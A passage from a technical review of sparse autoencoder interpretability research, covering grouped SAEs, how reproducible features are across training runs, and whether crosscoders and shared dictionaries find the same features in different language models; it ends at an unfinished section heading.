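*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that this setup favors a single group in a simple case. The data contain one concept of fixed strength $t$, spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. Only one group may be active for each input, each group has at least $d$ directions, and the penalty coefficient is positive but below $t^2/d$. Every optimal solution then puts the entire concept in one group, whose directions span exactly the concept's subspace. If two groups divided the inputs,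 each would still have to cover all $d$ dimensions, which would raise the total loss.

The theorem describes the best possible solutions, which training may not find. Extending it to several concepts requires their subspaces to be nearly orthogonal. Even with one concept, the directions within the group are determined only up to a rotation, so they have no individual meaning. Someone still has to work out what positions in the subspace represent.

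In a test on artificial data, a TopK SAE fragmented concepts only when it had too few active features, as the covering bound suggests. Each input mixed four concepts from a set of 256, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 active features, the SAE used about 32 features for each 16-dimensional concept, or two per dimension. With 32 active features, it used about 647, and explained variance within those concepts fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. Four-dimensional concepts took about eight features in both cases. With 64 active numbers, SASA covered a 16-dimensional concept with an average of 1.2 groups of 16 directions. Allowing a TopK SAE more active features may therefore achieve much of what groups do.

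#### Results on GPT-2

For GPT-2, the researchers compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. All had 24,576 directions, which SASA arranged in 4,096 groups of six, and all trained on 300 million tokens. The table gives the mean absorption scores, where lower is better, for first letters and for ten families of related concepts:

| Active numbers | Families, best other SAE | Families, SASA | First letters, best other SAE | First letters, SASA |
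|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32.0% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 10.7% |
| 120 | 46.4% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| 240 | 54.3% | 45.7% | 23.1% | 21.5% |

SASA's advantage on families is large at the two sparser settings, but part of it may come from group size. The family test counts a whole group as one unit, and a group of six features is less likely to miss a case than a single feature.

In another test, a classifier had to identify which member of a family was present using six numbers from either method's dictionary. With 120 active numbers, it was right 86.2% of the time for SASA and 68.9% for the best other SAE. With 24 numbers, the scores were 94.8% and 86.7%. The ordinary SAE therefore contains much of the same information but spreads it over more features.

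SASA's reconstructions were worse. A reconstruction scores 100% if the model predicts the next token as well with it as with the original activations, and 0% if the model does as badly as with activations set to zero. With 12,288 directions and 60 active numbers, SASA scored 97.3%, while the other three scored at least 99.2%.

#### Months in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

Earlier work on an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 found clusters of 9 features for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. A single SASA group of six directions fires on all of these and on seasons. The researchers show the group's months and seasons arranged in a circle, but they made this plot by fitting a projection to the calendar order. With twelve months and six coordinates, such a fit would be expected to explain over half of the variation in the target positions even if the coordinates were random.

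The experiments on Mistral-7B, a larger open model, provide stronger evidence. The researchers selected the group that best detected month names and used prompts like "The report is due in June. The report is due in", which the model normally completes with a month. Removing the group's eight-dimensional subspace from the activation at the first month name lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the subspace of the next-best month group lowered it only to 85.9%.

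In the reverse test, they replaced the first month with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp". Adding the group's average output for month names raised the probability of a month from 5.6% to 34.6%, and adding twice that output raised it to 78.7%. Adding a random direction as large as the doubled output raised it to only 5.9%.

These results show that the group carries much of the information that a word is a month. They don't show whether the group represents the order of the months, because the measure adds up the probabilities of all twelve month names. The researchers also didn't repeat the interventions with features from an ordinary SAE, so the experiment can't show that groups work better than single features.

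SASA reconstructed activations better than a published L1 SAE for Mistral-7B, explaining 98.6% of the variance compared with 96.7%. It used half as many directions, half the training data and 80 active numbers instead of 285. But the two differ in several ways besides grouping, including the L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage.

### How much of the conflict groups can resolve

For continuous concepts, some of the conflict between general and specific features comes from treating each direction as a separate unit. For example, a "weekday" feature and a "Tuesday" feature both describe the plane that contains the days of the week, but the "Tuesday" feature specifies a position in it. A wider dictionary may simply divide that plane more finely.

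It's less clear how much of a typical dictionary this explains. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts in Llama that were likely to vary continuously. If SAEs were tiling common manifolds very finely, many features should point in nearly the same direction as another feature. Michaud and colleagues looked for such features in the Gemma Scope SAEs, but found at most 10 to 100 per SAE with a neighbor at a similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbors never fired.

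Published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B contain clusters of related features. The SASA paper reports that the median ratio of features in a cluster to dimensions needed to explain 80% of its variance is 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. This is some redundancy, but far less than runaway tiling would produce. However, clustering by direction would miss groups whose members point in different directions, so neither check rules out coarser tiling.

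Absorption lowers the training loss even when concepts aren't curved, for example when "starts with S" and "short" each have a single direction. Putting both concepts in one group would avoid a gap in when the group fires, but its firing would no longer show which concept was present. The best group size also depends on which kind of absorption is measured. In GPT-2 dictionaries with 12,288 directions and 30 active numbers, groups of two had less first-letter absorption than groups of six (7.7% versus 14.9%) but more absorption in concept families (19.3% versus 7.9%).

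Groups also don't remove the incentive to merge independent concepts that often occur together, such as legal text and percent signs. They don't help with concepts that are too rare to get a feature, like many of the London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet. With the same number of directions, a dictionary arranged in groups of six has a sixth as many units to assign to concepts.

Many concepts need only one direction, so a group gives them more dimensions than necessary. In another test on artificial data, SASA groups of ten directions used an average of 7.1 dimensions to represent a one-dimensional concept. With the penalty on singular values, they still used an average of 4.2.

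## Which features reappear when training is repeated

Paulo and Belrose compared two TopK SAEs of width 32,768 trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed differed. Under their strict definition of a match, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs of width 131,072 shared 30%.

Some features that are missing from a second run appear in a third. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and counted the features that had no match in any other run. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary were still unique to it. The share fell slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the data better than one that falls to zero.

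Many of the unmatched features have clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The Hungarian algorithm paired it with a feature for word fragments, often in foreign languages, with a similarity of only about 0.1. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a significant fraction of those found in a single run also scored well.

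Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's loss having many local optima. At a local optimum, no small change to the dictionary would reduce the loss, and different starting weights can lead to different optima.

### What makes a dictionary more reproducible

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. As before, a stable feature has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and an unstable one in at most 5%:

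| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 SAEs are the most reproducible, and this isn't only because they explain less variance. The L1 SAE with 91 active features explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, but has far more stable features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty. However, *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs agreed best. Its measure averages the similarity of all matched pairs, and its L1 SAE had many features that almost never fired, which lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on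 how well training keeps rare features in use.

Within the TopK family, allowing more active features makes the dictionary less reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose also found. This is likely because the extra slots go to small leftover errors, which many different features could reduce about equally well. Allowing more active features also tends to reduce absorption, so a setting that leaves fewer gaps in general features can make the dictionary as a whole harder to reproduce.

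Wider dictionaries usually share a smaller proportion of their features between training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when an SAE with only 15 features was retrained five times, an average of 93.3% of the features matched between runs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalized the size of the SAE's weights, and the share of features common to runs with different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left only about 1,700 of 16,384 features in use, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from this smaller effective width.

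The effect of width varies between models and layers, so the share of unstable features measured on one layer can't simply be applied to another. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 features, that share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first as training got longer, then leveled off at about 8%, so stopping training too soon doesn't fully explain the instability.

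### How stable and unstable features differ

The most detailed comparison comes from the 96 TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 64 active features. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Just over half were stable, about a tenth were unstable, and the remaining 38% were spread widely in between. For the overall average to be 75%, this middle group must have averaged roughly 60%.

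Stable features fire more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern on Pythia-160M. In their TopK SAEs, the average similarity of matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable features by removing features of each kind from the reconstruction in separate tests. Unstable features fire less often, so they removed four for every stable feature. This more than made up for the difference, since four unstable features have a combined firing rate of 0.72% of tokens (4 × 0.18%), compared with 0.44% for one stable feature. Removing the unstable features lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. The pattern was the same when they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and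 measured how well it predicted the next token.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers kept those that scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fires on words beginning with "Tro" or on punctuation, while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

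These are differences between averages. Some stable features also detect substrings, and the unmatched Supreme Court feature has a specific, recognizable subject. The removal test also averages over all tokens, so a feature for something rare could matter a great deal whenever it fires and still have almost no effect on the average.

### Noise or an arbitrary choice of basis

A feature can fail to reappear for two reasons. Its direction may be noise, with nothing like it in other runs, or every run may cover the same region of activation space but divide it into features with different directions.

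Suppose one run learns four features with directions $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, all at right angles. Another run learns

$$\tfrac12(a+b+c+d),\quad \tfrac12(a+b-c-d),\quad \tfrac12(a-b+c-d),\quad \tfrac12(a-b-c+d).$$

Each feature in the second run has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with each feature in the first, so no pair counts as a match. But the two sets of features span the same four-dimensional subspace. They are different bases for it, where a basis is a set of directions that can be combined to reach every point in the subspace.

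Comparing subspaces can therefore distinguish between the two explanations. In this example, the first run's subspace fully contains the second run's features. If the features were noise in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, a four-dimensional subspace from one run would capture on average 4/768, or about 0.5%, of the squared length of another run's features.

Gerasimov and colleagues applied this idea to their dictionaries. They found the main directions along which one run's unstable features vary, and measured how much of another run's unstable features these directions capture. The subspace spanned by one run's directions closely approximated those from the other runs. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable features from their directions alone. It worked almost as well on a different run, with an F1 score of about 0.73 for features that never reappeared.

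Unstable features aren't pure noise, but the region they share is large. Measured by effective rank, they occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. A random direction would lie mostly inside a region of that size, so the classifier is stronger evidence of structure. It shows that unstable features differ from the rest in a way that carries over to new runs.

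The researchers also built artificial data in which this kind of ambiguity should arise. It contained 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions, 80 with directions spread over the whole space and 20 crowded into a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight concepts. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 spread-out concepts almost perfectly with every seed, but features for the crowded concepts reappeared only about 25% of the time. The subspaces those features spanned were still more alike across runs than chance would explain.

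This simulation shows that crowding concepts into few dimensions is enough to make their features unstable. It is less convincing as an example of a pure choice of basis. Directions within about 45 degrees of each other count as a match, so twenty features spread around the plane in each run would nearly all have matched. The learned features probably also pointed partly out of the plane, mixing in other concepts.

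Spare capacity can also make features vary between runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data built from only 80 concepts. The average similarity between the true concepts and their best matches was 0.95, but the average between two runs was only 0.77. With more features than concepts, several features can fit the same concept almost equally well, and which ones the SAE learns varies between runs. The same can happen when an SAE covers a curved concept with local features, since the features could sit at many different positions along the curve.

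A shared subspace doesn't show that a model stores recognizable concepts there. All the runs use the same data, so whatever the stable features fail to reconstruct will tend to lie in the same directions each time. Gerasimov and colleagues present their account as one mechanism that can produce instability, and don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

### More data changes the features more than the scores

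Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a match, as well as a looser one without the 0.7 cut-off. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

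| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, L1 | Same partner at any similarity, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% | 80.2% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% | 83.5% |

Most performance measures for the BatchTopK SAEs hardly changed over the same range. Increasing the training data from 50 million to 500 million tokens improved the score for preserving the model's predictions by 0.002 and the average description score by 0.003, and it lowered the accuracy of single-feature classifiers by 0.006. The main exception was the score on a test of removing knowledge from the model, which improved by 0.047. A developer who only needs good average scores could train on far less data, but most of the features would then have no close counterpart in the reference.

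The last column of the table is much weaker evidence of agreement. One pair of middling similarity from the L1 SAEs matched a feature for medical words with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance, so the runs may have started from the same weights. A shared start would inflate the matches. The comparison is always with a single reference run, so it doesn't show how many features two full-length runs would share.

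Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data should make two dictionaries converge under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that the loss has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its features, and that training gets close to it. If several bases are equally good, the first condition fails, and more data alone wouldn't remove the ambiguity. That would fit the plateau of about 8% that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

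*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can score well on some tests without reproducible features. One experiment used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training. Two such SAEs with different seeds would share practically no features. Yet with 225 active features, single-feature classifiers built on this SAE were right 70% of the time, the same as for a fully trained one. The SAE has tens of thousands of features, so some will fit almost any concept by chance. Its reconstructions were much worse than the fully trained SAE's, however, so reconstruction error did distinguish the two. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

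### Reproducible features can still be wrong

Some evidence suggests that a feature found in every run is something the model really represents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, stable features largely disappeared, although many features still received high description scores. In Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, runs also agreed more when the SAEs recovered more of the true concepts, provided the SAEs had the right number of features.

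But retraining reveals only errors that vary with the seed. If the training objective favors a mistake, every run may produce it. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with an average of 11 active concepts per input. When an SAE could use only five features at a time, every feature mixed concepts that tended to occur together. These mixtures reflect correlations in the data, so a new seed would probably produce similar ones.

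Flawed features also seem to reappear in real dictionaries. In the narrowest SAE that Peng and colleagues retrained, nearly all the features reappeared, including many that are probably blends. Absorption could be just as reproducible, because it lowers the training loss whatever the starting weights.

Reproducibility alone is also a poor basis for choosing between methods. Principal components are the same every time they are computed on the same data, because the computation needs no random start, but they often mix many concepts. On GPT-2, JumpReLU SAEs have more stable features than TopK SAEs. But on artificial data with common and rare concepts, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true concepts and JumpReLU SAEs recovered less than 10%.

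If a feature has no match in other training runs, there is good reason to doubt that it is a basic unit of the model. Finding a match in every run rules out only one kind of error, so checking for blends also requires comparing dictionaries of different widths, and checking for absorption requires looking for inputs where the feature should have fired but didn't.

### Building a dictionary from several runs

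Combining runs should help if each run finds only some of the features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from independently trained SAEs, adding a feature only if its similarity to every feature already in the pool was below 0.7. They estimated how often each pooled feature reappeared, used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

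Even with a modest number of source runs, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens, so unstable features make a poor dictionary as a group.

Directions that reappear less often still seem to help with reconstruction, since some features in the most reproducible dictionary drifted towards them during the brief training. The finished dictionary had mixed results on practical tests. It had a higher average description score than an ordinary TopK SAE (0.850 against 0.818), and its single-feature classifiers were more accurate (0.673 against 0.656). It scored lower on two tests of removing a concept by ablating 20 features (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

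Selecting the most reproducible features can also exclude useful ones, which these averages may not show. Rare concepts are the least likely to get a stable feature, so a feature like the one for Supreme Court citations could be left out even though its description is accurate. For someone studying legal text, that might be the most useful feature in the dictionary.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this loss by keeping every feature from eight runs. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest counterpart in another combined dictionary was 0.73, compared with 0.20 for single SAEs with the same total number of features. Part of this gain comes from having more chances to match, because they compared five combined dictionaries and a feature's counterpart could be in any of 32 other SAEs. A feature that reappears in only a fifth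 of runs would have a match in at least one of those 32 more than 99.9% of the time.

Keeping every feature also fills the dictionary with near-duplicates. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 gender-related features to try to stop a classifier from using gender to tell professors from nurses. On a scale where 1 means matching a classifier trained on balanced data, the combined dictionary scored 0.021 and the single large SAE scored 0.047. The combined dictionary probably scored lower because many of its 20 features were copies of one another, so other gender features were left in place.

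## Which features are shared between different models

Two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than half of their features. Differences between SAEs trained on different models can therefore come from the SAEs as well as from the models, so a feature without a counterpart in the other SAE isn't necessarily unique to its model.

Claims of universality vary in strength. The weakest is that two models' features have a similar overall geometry, with related features arranged in similar ways. A stronger claim is that individual features match, so that a feature in one model fires on the same text as its counterpart in the other. The strongest is that matching features have the same causal role, so that changing either one affects its model's output in the same way.

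### Similar geometry among the features that match

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that SAE feature spaces have similar geometry in different models. They ran two models on the same web text and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They dropped pairs that responded to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose two features had no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

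The researchers compared the arrangement of the remaining features in two ways. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of these that correlate best across the feature pairs, and averages the correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) lists the distances between all features within each model and correlates the two lists by rank. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features, and RSA gave 0.195, compared with about 0.0004.

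Both results are far above chance, but they indicate different degrees of similarity. SVCCA can stretch and rotate each space before comparing them, while RSA compares the distances unchanged. An RSA score of 0.195 means the distances between features in one model only weakly predict those in the other.

Groups of features with related meanings often had similar representations across models too. For 24 pairs of emotion features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. Country features in two generations of Gemma scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

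The filters selected pairs that already agreed, so these scores don't measure similarity for the other 80% or so of features. Many of those may lack a match because of the SAEs rather than the models. Only 7% of pairs passed the filters in a comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are closely related models but had SAEs of different types and widths. The method also requires both models to use the same tokenizer.

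### Agreement on content but not on organization

Two models can have dedicated components for the same concepts and still process those concepts differently. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) measured the same programming concepts in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. It used neurons instead of SAE features because a neuron has the same definition in every model.

For a concept such as Python's "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contained a loop and varied everything else. The comparison prompts contained the word "for" where it didn't start a loop, such as in a comment. The concept fraction is the share of neurons active on every loop prompt that weren't also active on every comparison prompt. A high fraction means the model responds to the loop itself and not just to the word.

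Largely the same concepts had high fractions in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for 58 Python concepts and 0.67 for 57 Rust concepts. For both languages, the most concept-specific layers were around 17 to 19 in Qwen but 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. For six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen already had many active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none before layer 10.

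Wilam concludes that universality is a property of content and not of how a model organizes its computation. The agreement on content is fairly modest, though. Both models devote a relatively large or small share of neurons to the same concept, but this does not imply that any neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. That share also depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is a property of the programming language that both models process. Comparing only two models cannot show whether the differences come from their data, their architecture or chance.

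The evidence is weaker still for shared causal roles. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were most alike on problems where their reasoning failed, and the similarity collapsed once they started generating answers. The shared information also didn't drive those answers. The paper attributes the similarity to hard problems spreading a model's attention widely, which makes representations more alike whatever strategy each model has learned. Similar geometry may therefore come mostly from the text rather than from similar reasoning.

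### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder makes it unnecessary to match features after training, because it learns one dictionary for several models at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* applies the method to successive checkpoints of a model in training; as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, each source has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use one list of features. For models A and B reading the same text, and leaving out the decoders' constant offsets, a TopK version computes

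$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E^A x^A + E^B x^B + b)\big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = D^A f, \qquad \hat{x}^B = D^B f.$$

Feature $i$ therefore has a single activation $f_i$ but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. Training minimizes the two models' reconstruction errors together. To judge whether a feature is shared, researchers usually compare the lengths of its directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

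A value near 1 means the feature helps rebuild only model A, a value near 0 means it helps only with B, and a value near 0.5 means it helps with both.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different tokenizers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extend a window of tokens in each model until the windows contain the same text, then pair the activations.

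#### The bias towards shared features

Crosscoder training tends to favor shared features because each one reduces the error for both models. Suppose that omitting a concept adds 1 to the error for each model that represents it, on every token where the concept occurs. For a concept found on 0.1% of tokens, a feature then reduces the average error per token by 0.002 if both models represent the concept and by 0.001 if only one does. An exclusive concept must therefore be twice as common as a shared one to justify including it in the dictionary. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulations, every type of crosscoder they tried learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones.

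A crosscoder can also label features as shared when they aren't. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes this problem in crosscoders that learn groups of directions. On artificial data with 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model, training often put a concept exclusive to model A and one exclusive to model B into the same group. If the group has two numbers, A's decoder can use one and B's decoder the other, so the group looks shared even though it contains no shared concept. An ordinary crosscoder is less prone to this error because each feature has only one number, which both decoders must multiply.

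*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports possible false sharing in an ordinary crosscoder too. It compares a standard (dense) language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Many features counted as shared based on the lengths of their directions in the two models, but those directions had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper takes this as a sign that the standard training objective overestimates sharing. But if the two models were trained separately, a truly shared feature could also have unrelated directions in them.

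#### Reserving parts of the dictionary

One correction reserves part of the dictionary for shared features. These have the same decoder weights in both models and can be active more often, so they absorb what the models have in common and leave the other features to represent differences. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) forces 6% of decoder directions to be shared when it compares base models with versions trained to behave better. The correction best suits closely related models like these, because sharing a direction assumes that the two models' axes correspond.

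Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder also reserves space for differences between the models, dividing the dictionary into a part for model A, a part for model B and a shared part. Features in A's part aren't computed from B's activations or used to reconstruct them, so B's reconstruction error can't push them towards becoming shared.

The test used artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which about 51 were exclusive to each model. The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one whose only reserved part was for shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the realistic case. But it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts in an exclusive part and features that matched no concept.

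Separating the parts doesn't seem to make reconstruction worse. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on a base model and a version of it trained to use tools. The average training error was 0.031 both with and without the separation.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B and found several Qwen features for pro-China narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder learned only one broad feature of this kind, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

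To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They passed a feature's direction through the map, steered each model with its own version, and had a Claude model rate how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved parts got the highest exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided features from the standard crosscoder. This supports the method, although a feature would also score as exclusive if the linear map mapped it inaccurately.

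Another weakness of the reserved parts is that training pushes features into them whether or not the models differ. Even two identical copies of a model could end up with "exclusive" features, because any useful feature lowers the error of the model it belongs to.

### When training creates the agreement

The activations of a shared feature may agree across models only because the training procedure makes them agree. An ordinary crosscoder uses the same activation for both models. Other designs give each model its own activations but choose one set of active features for all of them. SPARC, introduced for image and multimodal models, adds up each feature's encoder outputs across all models and keeps the features with the largest totals.

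This joint selection can produce a high correlation from unrelated activations. Suppose that it switches on a feature for a fraction $p$ of tokens, and that the strengths in two models on those tokens are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. On all other tokens both activations are zero. When $p$ is small, the correlation over all tokens is approximately

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

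This is 0.8 if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 0.94 if the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean. The models appear to agree because the selection rule guarantees that the feature is on or off in both at the same time.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained SPARC on four small language models and compared selecting features jointly with letting each model select its own. The median correlation between models was 0.937 with joint selection and 0.000 with separate selection.

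The median of zero exaggerates the disagreement, however. When each model selected features on its own, Gemma used only about 7,700 of SPARC's 32,768 features, while OLMo used about 31,000. On the features Gemma used, its activations correlated with the other models' at 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs of models agreed about equally well on individual tokens, but most of their features fired rarely and didn't correlate. Joint selection had mostly picked widely shared features, which hid the rest.

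#### What a null crosscoder can rule out

A crosscoder can also make features look specific when they aren't. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker et al., 2026) controls for this with a null crosscoder, though it compares languages and historical periods in parliamentary speech rather than models. The null crosscoder is trained on the same data with the same procedure, but with the language or period labels shuffled across sentences. Shuffling removes any systematic difference, so any feature that still looks specific to one language or period is an artefact. The paper relies on the division into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one. It also avoids an L1 penalty, which can shrink a shared feature more in one condition than in another and so make it look specific.

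Ognev and colleagues shuffle the pairing of features after training, which brings the correlations down to about zero. This rules out chance as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out that training made the original pairs agree, since nothing in training made the shuffled pairs agree. The control therefore doesn't detect falsely shared features. To look for those, one could train a joint dictionary on models given unrelated texts and count the features that still appear shared.

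### SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that several models could use one dictionary, either together or alone. They trained it on Qwen3 1.7B and three models with about 1 billion parameters each: Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. Each model has its own encoder and decoder.

For each piece of text, the encoder of model $m$ computes a list of activations $a_m$. In half of the training steps, the active features are

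$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right).$$

Dividing by the length of $a_m$ gives every model a similar influence. In an earlier run without this division, Gemma's much larger activations accounted for 93% of the total. In the other half of the steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all four, which prepares each encoder to work alone later. Every model keeps its own activation strengths for the selected features.

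Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the loss for $N$ models is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_m \frac{\lVert x_m - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2}{\lVert x_m \rVert^2} \;+\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} \frac{\lVert x_{m'} - \hat{x}_{m \to m'} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{m'} \rVert^2}.$$

The first part is each model's ordinary reconstruction error. The second part uses $\hat{x}_{m \to m'}$, a reconstruction of model $m'$ from the feature activations of model $m$, after rescaling. This part is small only if the feature at a given index, such as feature 500, carries similar information in every model.

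SharedSAE reconstructed activations almost as well as SAEs trained separately for each model. When each model selected features on its own, SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs (0.803 versus 0.831 on average). Replacing a model's activations with the reconstructions preserved its next-token predictions about equally well, with scores out of 1 of 0.957 for SharedSAE and 0.963 for the separate SAEs.

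The activations also agreed much better across models than those of separate SAEs:

| Features compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs for different models, matched afterwards | 0.43 |
| Separate SAEs for one model with different seeds, matched afterwards | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting alone | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, joint selection | 0.90 |

The gap between SharedSAE's correlation of 0.79 and the 0.43 for separate SAEs partly reflects how the SAEs were trained, so it doesn't show that the models are 1.8 times as similar as previously thought. Two SAEs for the same model reached only 0.77, so some of the disagreement between separate SAEs comes from retraining. SharedSAE's training also rewards agreement directly. In a test with an earlier configuration, removing the second part of the loss lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 but hardly changed how well each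 model's activations were rebuilt. A common dictionary can therefore fit the models' activations, but other dictionaries can fit them about as well.

#### Attaching new models

Ognev and colleagues added new models to a shared dictionary by freezing its features and training only a new encoder and decoder for each model. Models held out from the original four and added this way reached, working alone, about 98% of the explained variance of their own SAEs on average. A newer Qwen model with a partly different architecture reached 97%, and an instruction-tuned Llama and a model from Tencent did about as well as with their own SAEs. The held-out models' activations also correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if they had been included from the start.

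This is better evidence of sharing than the results for the original four, since the added models did not influence the features. But it shows only that a trained encoder can find the same information in each model. All the models processed the same text, and any good language model is likely to represent that a word is "free" or that a sentence is hypothetical.

#### Descriptions transfer better than effects

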